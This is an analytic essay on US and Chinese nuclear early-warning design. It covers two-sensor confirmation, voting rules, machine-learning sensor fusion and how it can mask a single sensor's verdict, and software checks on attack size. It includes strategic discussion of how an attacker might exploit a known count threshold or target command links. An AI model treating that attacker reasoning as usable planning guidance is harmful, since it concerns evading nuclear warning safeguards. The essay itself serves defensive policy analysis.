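On the crisis day in the earlier example, a satellite report alone is about 78% likely to be real, but a double report is more than 99% likely to be real, even with the 1% share of common causes. This assumes that the crisis does not create new common causes, which it might do by putting forces on alert and equipment under strain.

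### Where common causes come from

Nobody has published a figure for the share of common causes in the American system, so the 1% is only an illustration. The public evidence does suggest where to look for common causes.

Faults in shared equipment are the clearest example, because a computer that receives both satellite and radar data can display an attack that neither sensor detected. This happened in 1979, when test data reached the live system, and at a later point in the system in 1980, when a chip failed. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and these faults caused two of them. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, although NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980.

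Four conferences are too few to give a reliable rate. But if half of all false alarms began in equipment that could produce false reports from both sensors, a double report in the example would have about a 0.2% chance of being real. The 1% figure may therefore be too high for a system that compares the sensors only after their data have passed through a shared computer.

The solution in 1980 was to use separate paths. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts, but the other radars reported only to NORAD. In a land-based attack over the Arctic, the other command posts would have received the satellite data directly but depended on NORAD for confirmation from the northern radars. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out until after the June alarms.

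A duplicate message can also be mistaken for confirmation from a second sensor. Hayes quotes a passage from Strategic Command's instruction about sending each report over both a fast link and a slower one built to survive an attack. Software at the receiving end has to delete the second copy.

Real rockets are a different kind of common cause, because both sensors can report them correctly. The research rocket of 1995 and the Soviet missiles of March 1980 were hot, solid and moving, so a satellite and a radar could both detect them. Dual phenomenology can establish that a rocket exists, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether the rocket is an attack. Radar tracking helps when it shows the missile heading somewhere harmless. Otherwise, warning centers need other information, such as notice of planned launches. Strategic Command's instruction sorts domestic and cooperative launches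 by how likely the sensors are to detect them and whether they could become reportable events.

### Two out of two, or two out of three?

A voting rule sets how many sensors must agree before the system acts. Suppose each sensor has a probability *p* of giving a false alarm in some period and a probability *m* of missing a real attack. If both probabilities are small and the errors are independent, the approximate rates are as follows.

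| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks | If *p* and *m* are both 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *p* | *m* | 1% and 1% |
| Either of two | 2*p* | *m*² | 2% and 0.01% |
| Two out of two | *p*² | 2*m* | 0.01% and 2% |
| Two out of three | 3*p*² | 3*m*² | 0.03% and 0.03% |

Under two-out-of-two voting, both sensors have to make a mistake to cause a false alarm, but a mistake by either one is enough to miss an attack. Compared with a single sensor, false alarms fall a hundredfold and missed attacks double.

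Two-out-of-three voting lowers the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks. Any of the three pairs of sensors can cause a false alarm, which gives a rate of 3*p*², but the system misses an attack only if at least two sensors fail to detect it. Errors with a common cause also reduce this benefit. If 10% of each sensor's errors affected all three sensors at once, both rates would rise from 0.03% to about 0.12%.

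It is hard to find a suitable third sensor for missile warning. If it were a second satellite, the two satellites could outvote the radar, and the system could declare an attack on infrared evidence alone. Two radars could likewise outvote the satellite, and if they shared a design, both might mistake the moon for a missile. Voting guards against broken sensors but does not guarantee dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to detect the attack.

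The United States has a third system, based on different physics, that detects nuclear explosions. Hayes regards it as a way to confirm that someone has used a nuclear weapon. It cannot confirm an attack until a warhead explodes, so it is useful to a government that is willing to wait for the first explosion but not for launch on warning.

### What confirmation costs

The most obvious drawback of requiring two kinds of sensor is the delay. If NORAD assessed an attack from the satellite report alone and took the same half-minute that Marsh allowed after radar detection, it could finish about three minutes after launch. The President would then have about 24 minutes to decide how to respond to a land-based attack, or about six for a submarine attack. Waiting for radar leaves 17 to 21 minutes for a land-based attack and zero to three for a submarine attack.

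These figures use Marsh's three minutes for carrying out a launch order, but War on the Rocks describes planners who required at least five. With five, the President would have at most one minute to consider a submarine attack that radar had confirmed. Flights can also be shorter. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives a range of eight to 35 minutes. With an eight-minute flight, even using Marsh's three minutes, the President would have to order a launch within five minutes of the missile leaving the submarine, which is before the earliest radar detection in Marsh's timeline. A radar close to the launch might detect the missile somewhat sooner, but strict confirmation could still mean not launching before impact.

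Some people would welcome waiting, because the submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. The United States would lose some of its missiles in silos but gain protection against a mistaken launch. People who think those silo missiles are essential therefore have the most reason to object.

Gaps in coverage can also cause missed attacks. Strategic Command rates its infrared and radar systems separately and gives a system the top rating, green, if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. Two systems that each covered exactly 75% of the same area might overlap in only half of it. A strict two-sensor rule would then leave attacks from the other half unconfirmed, even with both systems rated green. Actual coverage may be much better than the minimum.

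War would widen the gaps. According to 2018 research from the Carnegie Endowment, China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack American warning sensors during a conventional war, and even limited strikes could make a nuclear attack harder to monitor. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can also blind a radar without damaging it. X-rays from the explosion ionize the air 60 to 80 kilometers up, and this layer absorbs the radar's signal. Postol estimates that for tens of minutes after Starfish, a 1962 American test at about 400 kilometers, a radar would have been unable to search the sky behind the explosion.

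The designer of a corroboration rule must decide in advance what happens when one kind of sensor is unavailable. If the rule still requires both kinds, the system cannot confirm any attack. If it accepts the remaining kind alone, it no longer protects against false alarms in a war, when people would be most inclined to believe one. The system could instead abstain, reporting the detection as impossible to confirm and leaving the judgment to the commander.

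Dual phenomenology also suits ballistic missiles better than other weapons. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, point out that bombers and cruise missiles give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so they are hard to confirm by satellite. A rule that required infrared evidence for every kind of nuclear attack would probably miss some attacks.

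### How safeguards loosen under pressure

Strategic Command's instruction requires theater operators to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. This requirement, called two-action release, is one safeguard that commanders can relax in a crisis.

In this procedure, one operator takes both actions while looking at the same data. Hayes stresses that it does not require a second person, and it does not require a second sensor either, though it is easy to confuse with stronger safeguards that do. The second action protects well against an accidental press, but an operator who believes a false report will press twice. Dropping it therefore makes accidental reports more likely, without removing any evidence that an attack is real.

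Theater units can accept this because they can correct a false report. The instruction requires them to send a cancellation immediately and announce it in a voice conference. If a fault keeps producing false data, they may have to disconnect the equipment that sends the reports.

The 78% figure for a single satellite report is a statistical reason to loosen a rule in a crisis. But errors are also more dangerous in a crisis, because the other side's forces may be on alert and may respond to any sign of preparation. Even if the figure justifies warning troops sooner, it doesn't justify firing missiles sooner.

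Hayes does not describe similar discretion over dual phenomenology, so two-action release is not evidence that commanders can waive the two-sensor check for a strategic attack. However, the instruction also provides for a backup operation with its own release rules if both main satellite-processing sites fail, and Strategic Command redacted how that operation would work.

### Does the rule bind a launch decision?

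Published descriptions of the American rule differ on how strict it is. Richter and Tom write that two different sources must confirm an incoming missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. Official and officially commissioned texts make more limited claims.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that signals must meet the two-sensor criteria "to be assessed as a viable threat." Human analysts first consider the scope of the apparent attack and the international situation, and a conference then reviews the evidence. The study also stresses that the President always has the option not to use nuclear weapons.

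The US Department of Defense uses weaker language in its handbook, writing that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment as credible as possible. The assessment combines sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgment and goes to the President "regardless of the type of event." The two accounts are compatible if dual phenomenology lowers confidence in a warning from one sensor but doesn't stop it from reaching the President.

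The rule may once have been stricter for military commanders than for the President. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, described instructions that authorized some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his account, these commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack before acting.

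No published rule bars a President from ordering a launch on the evidence of one sensor. Since the Reagan administration, US policy has been not to rely on launch on warning but to keep the option open. Reagan's directive also called for leaving Soviet planners highly uncertain about how the United States would respond. A public promise never to launch without radar confirmation would have reduced that uncertainty, which may be one reason no such promise exists.

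In 1979 and 1980, the US military took reversible steps without confirmation, such as sending up fighters and starting bomber engines. An automated version of the two-sensor rule would need two standards, one for alerting crews and a much higher one for telling the President that an attack is under way.

Even a rule that only informs the President could strongly influence the President's decision. Sankaran cites the physicist Richard Garwin's concern that the warning system leaves the decision maker only to endorse what the sensors and communications report. A President with a few minutes to act and two sensors in agreement would have little basis for disagreeing. Chambers and colleagues think a mistaken mass launch is extremely unlikely, partly because a President would rarely have good reason to order a mass launch, even after an incorrect assessment. Their argument depends on the President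 knowing that a confirmed warning can still be false, but the phrase "dual phenomenology" does not make that obvious.

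## Does merging sensor data with machine learning keep the sensors independent?

Dual phenomenology works only if someone can see the satellite and radar reports separately. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict, can make that impossible. Whether it does depends largely on at what stage the software merges the data.

### Three places to merge the data

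*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion for self-driving vehicles, divides the processing into three operations. E extracts features, which are numbers that summarize the raw data, such as how quickly a bright point moves. H turns features into a verdict, and G merges information from different sensors. The levels of fusion differ only in where G comes in the sequence. Here D₁ is the infrared data and D₂ is the radar data.

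| What the software merges | Calculation | Does each sensor have its own verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | H(E(G(D₁, D₂))) | No |
| Features | H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂))) | No, unless engineers add one |
| Verdicts | G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂))) | Yes |

When software merges raw signals, a single model processes the infrared readings and radar echoes together and produces one output, so nobody can later look up what the radar data alone implied. Engineers could blank out the infrared data and run the model again, but a model always trained on both may behave unpredictably with only one. Raw merging is also a poor fit for missile warning because the satellite loses the missile when its engines stop, possibly before the radar detects it.

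Merging features is the most common method in self-driving research. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) uses it to classify drones with a thermal camera, an optical camera and a radar. Each sensor has its own neural network, already trained to detect and classify flying objects. The fusion software computes a joint classification from numbers in a middle layer of each network, including 1,664 from the radar's. Each network could still produce its own classification, so the designers can choose whether to keep it.

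Software that merges verdicts processes each sensor's data separately until each sensor has its own verdict. Dual phenomenology is this kind of fusion, with two-out-of-two voting as the combining rule G.

### How one sensor can supply the whole score

In this example, an infrared model and a radar model each give the odds that a track is an attack, and the software multiplies them. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes even odds before either report, although a real system would have to start with far lower odds. The last column applies a two-sensor rule that requires at least 90% from each model.

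| Case | Infrared | Radar | Fused score | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 32:1 (97%) | 32:1 (97%) | 1,024:1 (99.9%) | Confirmed |
| Infrared certain, radar saw little | 10,000:1 (99.99%) | 1:10 (9%) | 1,000:1 (99.9%) | Not confirmed |
| Both lean toward attack | 4:1 (80%) | 4:1 (80%) | 16:1 (94%) | Not confirmed |

The fused score is 99.9% when both sensors indicate an attack with high confidence, and also when the infrared model indicates one with certainty but the radar evidence points against it. A commander who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart.

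Multiplying the odds is correct if the infrared model's odds are correct, but an unfamiliar fault can produce extreme confidence, as happened with the Soviet computer in 1983. If 1 in 100 false tracks gets the infrared model's top score, that score cannot justify odds above 100:1. With the doubtful radar, the fused odds then fall from 1,000:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. The case where both sensors are confident doesn't change, because neither model's odds exceeded 100:1.

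Averaging the two probabilities would give about 55% when the sensors disagree, which would at least look odd. However, Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, found that averaging logits, which are the logarithms of the odds in a yes-or-no problem, was crucial for accuracy. That method gives about 97% whether the sensors agree or disagree, so it again hides the difference.

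Training can make the imbalance worse. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) describes earlier research in which the better-performing sensor dominated training and the model learned too little from the weaker one. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports the same problem in three anomaly detectors that combined color images with depth data. One kind of data suppressed the other, even though the other worked well alone. A warning model with this fault might barely use the radar data it receives, but its output would still look like evidence from two sensors.

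Fusion can also hide a broken sensor. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that fusion methods can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is degraded. The officers of 1979 could trust the sensor readings that showed no attack only because they knew the sensors were working.

### What fusion gains

The last row of the table is the best argument for fusion. Neither sensor reaches 90%, so the two-sensor rule withholds confirmation, but their combined readings put the probability of an attack at 94%. If the attack is real, the rule can contribute to missing it. Merging the data before each sensor reaches a verdict may work even better, since a faint flash and a faint echo that match in time and position are stronger evidence than two uncertain verdicts. *InterFuserDVS* (2026), a paper on self-driving,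 notes that merging only the verdicts loses such low-level correlations.

Richter and Tom accept that fusion has benefits, including less noise and continued operation when a sensor fails. For example, if two sensors measure a missile's position with independent errors of the same size, averaging their measurements cuts the typical error by about 30%.

It is less certain that a fused system can tolerate a failed sensor. In tests with a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that fused models were more accurate than single-sensor models and harder to fool by tampering with one sensor. But *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) showed that ordinary training does not guarantee protection against noise in one source, and its models needed special training to gain that protection. According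 to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), one degraded sensor can harm the whole network when software merges raw data. Operators need to know when a fused system has lost its radar, even if the system copes well without it.

Fusion probably saves less time than its supporters hope. No software can obtain radar data before the missile enters the beam, so a fused system can avoid that wait only if it calculates a high enough confidence level without radar.

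### China's research on fused warning

China has built the radars and infrared satellites that dual phenomenology would require. The Pentagon believes these sensors allow China to launch a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. Richter and Tom think China probably does not require both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it launches a counterstrike.

Richter and Tom base this on Chinese military and technical writings. Researchers, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have proposed merging data from many sensors to recognize missiles faster and more automatically. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones while giving leaders more time to decide. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections,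 unlike American military analysts. Richter and Tom conclude that China would probably rather reduce false alarms with better technology than with a rule that slows its response. Operators with only minutes to act might trust a high-confidence result from the merged data instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

Richter and Tom name three signs that would suggest China does have a two-sensor safeguard:

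1. Fused results only advise or support, so operators probably check other sensors before reporting to leaders.
2. The system uses "dual algorithms," with a separate AI assessment for each type of sensor.
3. Leaders and political writers pay more attention to false alarms in strategic warning.

They found few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions. They also caution that such a secret system is hard to judge with high confidence, and that China could fuse data and still have a two-sensor rule.

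That caution is justified because technical journals are good evidence of what engineers are working on but weak evidence of what officers must do before reporting an attack. Some Chinese writers are aware of the danger. A 2021 article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Inferring officers' procedures from engineering work would also cast suspicion on the United States, which has a two-sensor rule but is also looking for fusion software.

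### What the Pentagon is looking for

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, wants software that merges satellite imagery, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, allows at most five seconds between the arrival of data and their display, with a goal of two. Outputs must include confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. The software must also send results directly to other machines to drive automated command-and-control processes.

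The request covers space and missile threats, not nuclear warning specifically. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, connects it with air and missile defense, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. A limit of a few seconds makes sense for that job.

Provenance would help an investigator trace a bad alert, but it would not provide a separate result from each sensor, which DIU did not request. In the example where the radar detected little, an accurate provenance record would still list both infrared and radar data as sources, and a hurried reader could take that to mean the two sensors agreed. If the score goes straight to another machine, the disagreement will matter only if someone has programmed that machine to check for it.

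A second American project uses only infrared data. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These are candidate tracks for operators to review, not the serious false alarms that Marsh counted. The new software uses dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, to classify each track as real or false. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, names Northrop Grumman as the developer and reports that the software was due to enter use in 2025.

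An 80% cut would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real one. The absence of missed events is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on how many real events the study included. If the mix of real and false tracks matched everyday operations, the study included only about 83 real events, and detecting all 83 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%.

This software keeps the sensors independent because it improves the satellite assessment before radar is involved. It could still weaken the two-sensor check by deleting a faint but real track that radar would have confirmed minutes later. Keeping rejected tracks in the background for software to compare with radar data would reduce that risk.

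### Keeping separate verdicts

Designers can use a fused score and keep the two-sensor check. The screen could show each sensor's result beside the fused one, and the system could reserve "confirmed" for cases where the separate results agree. If the infrared model gave 99.99% and the radar gave 9%, the commander would see both numbers and "not confirmed" beside the fused 99.9%. Two weak reports that agree would also reach the commander instead of disappearing. The fused score could still help operators track the missile or decide whether to alert crews.

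The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says no single level of fusion is best, and recommends merging features within one vehicle and sharing finished results between vehicles. A warning system could instead divide fusion by sensor type, merging data among infrared satellites and separately among radars, then comparing only the conclusions from each group.

Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, has built something similar for cars. Its paper *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the road, and the company tested them in separate fleets. Mobileye argues that the chance of missing a critical object is therefore the product of the two systems' individual chances. This assumes the car reacts if either system detects the object. Missile warning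 has the opposite priority and requires both sensors to confirm an attack, but it needs the same separation.

Mobileye also argues that engineers can validate two separate systems with much less data than one fused system. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic calculated in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) that this approach works only if the systems' errors are almost uncorrelated. Proving that they are takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

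Separate models can be at least as accurate as joint ones. Burenko and Vetrov trained a network on each type of data and averaged the outputs. In tests on images, sound, video and text, this did better than jointly trained networks of the same size. But when one type of data was much weaker than the other, small groups of networks did best without it. An engineer who cared only about average accuracy might therefore drop the weaker sensor, even though it could be the one that exposes a false alarm.

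### Why separate models can make the same mistake

Giving each sensor its own model does not make the models' errors independent. Engineers who want training examples of a nuclear missile attack have to simulate them. DIU lists the ability to generate or use synthetic data as an advantage for bidders.

A simulator can generate matching infrared and radar data from one imaginary launch, which is convenient for training a model for each sensor but gives both models the same gaps. If every large rocket rising from the north in the simulation is an attack, both models may learn to classify a research rocket like Norway's in 1995 as an attack. The sensors would be measuring different things correctly, but the shared simulator would have caused both models to make the same mistake, which is a common-cause failure.

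Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of simple image-recognition networks made errors on the same examples. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between their errors, and 1 means they always fail together. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks trained on the same data and 0.58 when they trained on separate data. Changing one network's design barely changed the correlation. In another experiment, five networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles, and the average correlation was about 0.25. This figure is only roughly comparable with the others because the task was different, and viewing an object from different angles is a poor substitute for using sensors that work on different physical principles.

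If each model is wrong with a small probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

P(both wrong) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

If each model's error rate *p* is 1%, two independent models are both wrong once in 10,000 cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong about once in 400 cases, and at 0.71 about once in 140. These correlations come from toy problems and may not apply to missile warning, but even a correlation of 0.01 would double the rate of joint errors.

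Using different algorithms on the same data sometimes helps. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found strong correlations between the errors of similar algorithms and often weaker ones between dissimilar algorithms. Buying from different companies may not be enough to make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models, including some from developers with no known connection, often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

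Using separate simulators built by separate teams would probably help more than changing the algorithm. So would training each model on real data from its own sensor, where such data exist. DIU requires companies to document their training data and how they generated them. With that documentation, an evaluator could at least check whether an infrared model and a radar model had learned from the same simulated launches.

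## Can a program judge whether an attack of that size is plausible?

A program can check the size of an attack without a second sensor because the warning system already counts missiles. Petrov's best-known reason for doubt was that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and a programmer could write that as a single comparison between the count and a threshold. The hard part is knowing how often a real attack would be that small.

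### Why a disarming attack would be large

A surprise attack meant to disarm the United States has to destroy its missiles before they can launch. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND study for the Air Force, counted 1,054 land-based missiles, each in its own hardened launcher. The 1,000 Minuteman silos stood three to seven nautical miles apart, so an attacker would have needed at least one warhead for almost every silo. Even with ten warheads on each missile, the attack would have required more than 100 missiles.

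The American force is smaller now, but it still includes hundreds of silo missiles. Chambers and colleagues regard Russia as the only potential adversary with enough weapons to consider a disarming strike. They think even a Russian strike would almost certainly fail, because Russia cannot find the submarines at sea. An attacker who fired five missiles at the silos would leave nearly the whole force intact and could expect retaliation. By this argument, a report of five missiles is more likely to come from a fault than from an attack.

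### The size check as a likelihood ratio

The count changes the odds of an attack in the same way as a radar report does:

odds after the count = odds before × P(count | attack) / P(count | fault)

Suppose that 1% of real attacks but 50% of faults would show five or fewer missiles. A report of five or fewer then divides the odds of an attack by 50, because 0.01 / 0.5 is 1/50. In the earlier peacetime example, the odds that a satellite alarm was real would fall from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 50,000. On the imaginary crisis day, the probability of an attack would fall from 78% to about 7%.

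A large count changes the odds of an attack much less. Under the same assumptions, 99% of real attacks and 50% of faults would show more than five missiles, so a report of 200 missiles only doubles the odds. In peacetime, that raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%.

A ratio of 1/50 is strong enough to outweigh two sensors. If a satellite and a radar agree, and the probability of an attack is 91%, a count of five missiles cuts it to about 17%. That result is suspect because the ratio may be different once radar has tracked the reported missiles. A sunlit cloud is then no longer a likely explanation, and the remaining ones, such as a research rocket, may produce a different mix of counts. Engineers would have to estimate the ratio again for the false alarms that get past the other checks.

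The 1% is the weakest number in the calculation. The next table changes it and leaves the 50% alone.

| Share of real attacks with five or fewer missiles | A small count divides the odds by | Chance that a peacetime alarm is real | Chance on the crisis day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 7% |
| 10% | 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 42% |
| 50% | 1 (no effect) | 1 in 1,000 | 78% |

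The choice hardly matters in peacetime, because the alarm is almost certainly false in every row, but it matters a great deal on the crisis day. A rule that dismissed small counts would halve false alarms, but it would also miss one real attack in 100 under the original assumption, and one in ten if the true share of small attacks were 10%.

Sankaran proposes training an algorithm on past false alerts to generate arguments, during a crisis, that a new alert is false. Past alerts could improve the estimate of how many faults produce small counts, but not the estimate of what share of real attacks would be small, because there have been no real attacks.

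### When the count misleads

The displays of 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, so a size check would have made both warnings look slightly more credible. A size check would generally do badly against test data, because people who write exercises try to make the attacks realistic. Podvig describes a Soviet case from January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show the system to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

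A size rule also has a timing problem, because even a massive strike may show only a few missiles in its opening seconds. If 80% of real attacks and 80% of faults show five or fewer missiles after 30 seconds, the ratio is 1 and the count provides no evidence. Several minutes later, the figures might be 1% for real attacks and 50% for faults. Like radar confirmation, a size rule therefore needs a "too early to tell" result.

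The software also has to keep a running total of launches instead of counting only the rockets burning at one moment. The three main stages of a Minuteman III burn for just under three minutes in total, according to figures in Builder and colleagues' study. If an attacker launched one such missile a minute, an infrared satellite would never detect more than three burning at once, however long the attack went on.

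An attacker might have a good reason to launch only a few missiles at first. According to the National Security Archive, planners at Strategic Air Command worried in 1968 about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from launching. If a few submarine missiles could keep the American force in its silos until the main strike arrived, the early count of incoming missiles would be most misleading when there was the least time to respond.

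A more exact count comes later. In the early 1970s Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, wrote that a new type of radar could give "absolute certainty as to the size of the attack." The Archive thinks he was too optimistic about how quickly such radars could provide useful information.

### Real attacks that could be small

The argument for a size check assumes that the attacker wants to destroy the silos. Other attacks need far fewer missiles.

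A strike on leaders or command links is probably the most dangerous exception. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, a chapter of a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists the fixed command centers, telephone switching stations, radio transmitters and satellite ground stations that an enemy could try to destroy. It warns that after a first attack, nobody could guarantee that land lines to the missile fields would still work or that fixed stations would still be broadcasting to submarines.

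One missile could be enough for a high-altitude burst. The same chapter estimates that a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere could create a sudden electric field of up to 50,000 volts per meter over large regions of the United States, damaging electrical equipment of all types. The explosion could also black out shortwave radio over very large distances for hours. Nuño and Standley, in War on the Rocks, describe a burst in space as a possible opening move in a surprise attack. They worry that an adversary could exploit watch officers' disbelief, for example by spreading evidence that the explosion was a meteorite.

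A country may also fire a few nuclear weapons to win a regional war or force its opponent to back down. Chambers and colleagues think an American president is most likely to consider prompt nuclear use after a regional attack of this kind, perhaps on ports, air bases or aircraft carriers. They consider an all-out strike on American nuclear forces the least likely of the emergencies they studied. If they are right, most real nuclear attacks might be small, and the 1% in the example would be far too low for a system that has to recognize every kind of nuclear attack. The 1% might still be reasonable for attacks on the silo fields alone.

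Accidental and unauthorized launches would probably be small too. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000) listed both among the threats from Russia and China in its study of missile defense. According to Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, the weapons scientist Herbert York warned in 1969 that launch on warning would be dangerous after a small or accidental Soviet attack as well as after a false alarm. A missile fired by mistake is a poor reason to start a nuclear war, so a size rule that discouraged retaliation would help. But if the same rule deleted the warning, people in the target area would lose their chance to take shelter.

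Finally, some countries have few missiles. Five missiles would be a tiny part of Russia's force but could be a large part of a small arsenal. Software could allow for this by setting a different threshold for each launch area. For a country with ten long-range missiles, a sensible threshold might be one, which is the same as having no size check.

### What an attacker could do with the threshold

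If a defender responds only to reports of at least a certain number of missiles, an attacker who knows that threshold can send one fewer. With a threshold of six, for example, the attacker can send five missiles, and the defender's software will treat them as a fault.

The software may dismiss five missiles, but people will notice five nuclear explosions. The attacker therefore has to consider retaliation after impact as well as before it. Let *G* be what the attacker gains from the damage, *R* what retaliation would cost the attacker, and *s* the chance that the defender can still retaliate after the explosions. The attacker's expected payoff is

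*G* − *sR*

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from an attack but lose 100 if the defender retaliated. Sending five missiles is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. Aiming them at silos would not reduce the chance nearly that far, but aiming them at the links between the President and the forces might, if those links had few backups. An attacker could therefore exploit the size rule mainly with a small attack that could prevent retaliation.

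This game assumes an attacker who carefully weighs losses against gains. Chambers and colleagues caution that leaders under extreme pressure may rely on mental shortcuts as much as on calculation, so some might attack even when the losses outweigh the gains.

The attacker could also fire several salvos, each just below the threshold. The program can largely defeat this tactic by adding up all launches over at least 30 minutes, the flight time of a land-based missile. By the time the total resets, the first warheads have exploded, and the defender no longer needs the warning system to know the attack is real.

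### Hiding the threshold, randomizing it or using it to delay

Keeping *T* secret would make an attacker less sure how many missiles could get through. Governments have long valued this sort of uncertainty. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep the Soviets guessing about whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational." In 1970, Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, had accepted that uncertainty might deter the Soviets, but thought that a mistaken view of American policy would create more danger than it removed.

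Keeping the threshold secret does not protect against an attacker who needs only one missile, because one missile falls below any threshold that filters anything out. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find a badly chosen threshold. Podvig names secrecy and the separation of departments as obstacles to learning from past nuclear incidents.

Randomizing the threshold has similar limits. If the software picks *T* each day from the whole numbers 2 to 10, with equal chances, an attacker who sends five missiles escapes a response on five days out of nine, when *T* is six or more. An attacker who sends one always escapes. The uncertainty also harms the defender, because a false report of five missiles now passes the check on the other four days. Officers would have to accept that the same sensor data could count as an attack on Monday and a fault on Tuesday.

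A better design lets a small count delay the response without cancelling the warning. The system would still alert commanders, keep tracking the missiles and allow reversible steps, such as moving leaders to safety and getting bombers into the air. It would hold back only a recommendation to launch missiles, until the count rose or other evidence, possibly a nuclear explosion, confirmed the attack. An attacker who sent *T* − 1 missiles would delay retaliation by some minutes but would not escape it.

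Delay fails if waiting those minutes would leave the defender unable to retaliate at all. The rule therefore needs an exception for missiles heading toward the capital or major command centers, and software can apply it only as well as it can predict where the missiles are going. Radar gives the best prediction, but that prediction may come too late for a missile launched from a nearby submarine.

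### What waiting costs

The Carnegie Endowment sorts the possible outcomes of a warning by whether the attack is real and whether the President orders an immediate response. If the attack is not real and the President waits, the result is only a close call. The other outcomes can be disastrous, but the harm from waiting during a real attack depends heavily on the attack's size.

Let *C* be the harm of launching missiles on a false alarm, and let *B* be the benefit, in a real attack, of launching at once instead of later. Launching at once makes sense only if the probability of a real attack is above

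*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is a tenth of *C*, the President should be at least 91% sure the attack is real before launching promptly. If *B* is a thousandth of *C*, the threshold rises to 99.9%. A small count therefore weakens the case for a prompt launch in two ways. It makes the attack less likely to be real, and it makes a prompt response less valuable if the attack is real. The second effect is a firmer basis for a rule because it doesn't depend on guessing how many real attacks would be small.

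For a small strike on the silos, *B* is close to zero. Chambers and colleagues write that a president would face "scant pressure" to launch the targeted missiles, because hundreds of other missiles, the bombers, and the submarines would remain. They think the pressure would be high only during a massive strike that seemed likely to succeed.

Some analysts doubt that it should be high even then. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Montoya and Kemp argue that even after a large Russian attack, enough silo missiles would survive to carry out the planned retaliation, without counting the submarines. If the attack were genuine, the United States would retaliate anyway, so by their reasoning the option to launch early adds launches only when the alarm is false. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* replies that they misjudge how removing the option would affect deterrence.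 This dispute matters less for a report of five missiles, because nearly all of the force would survive whichever side is right.

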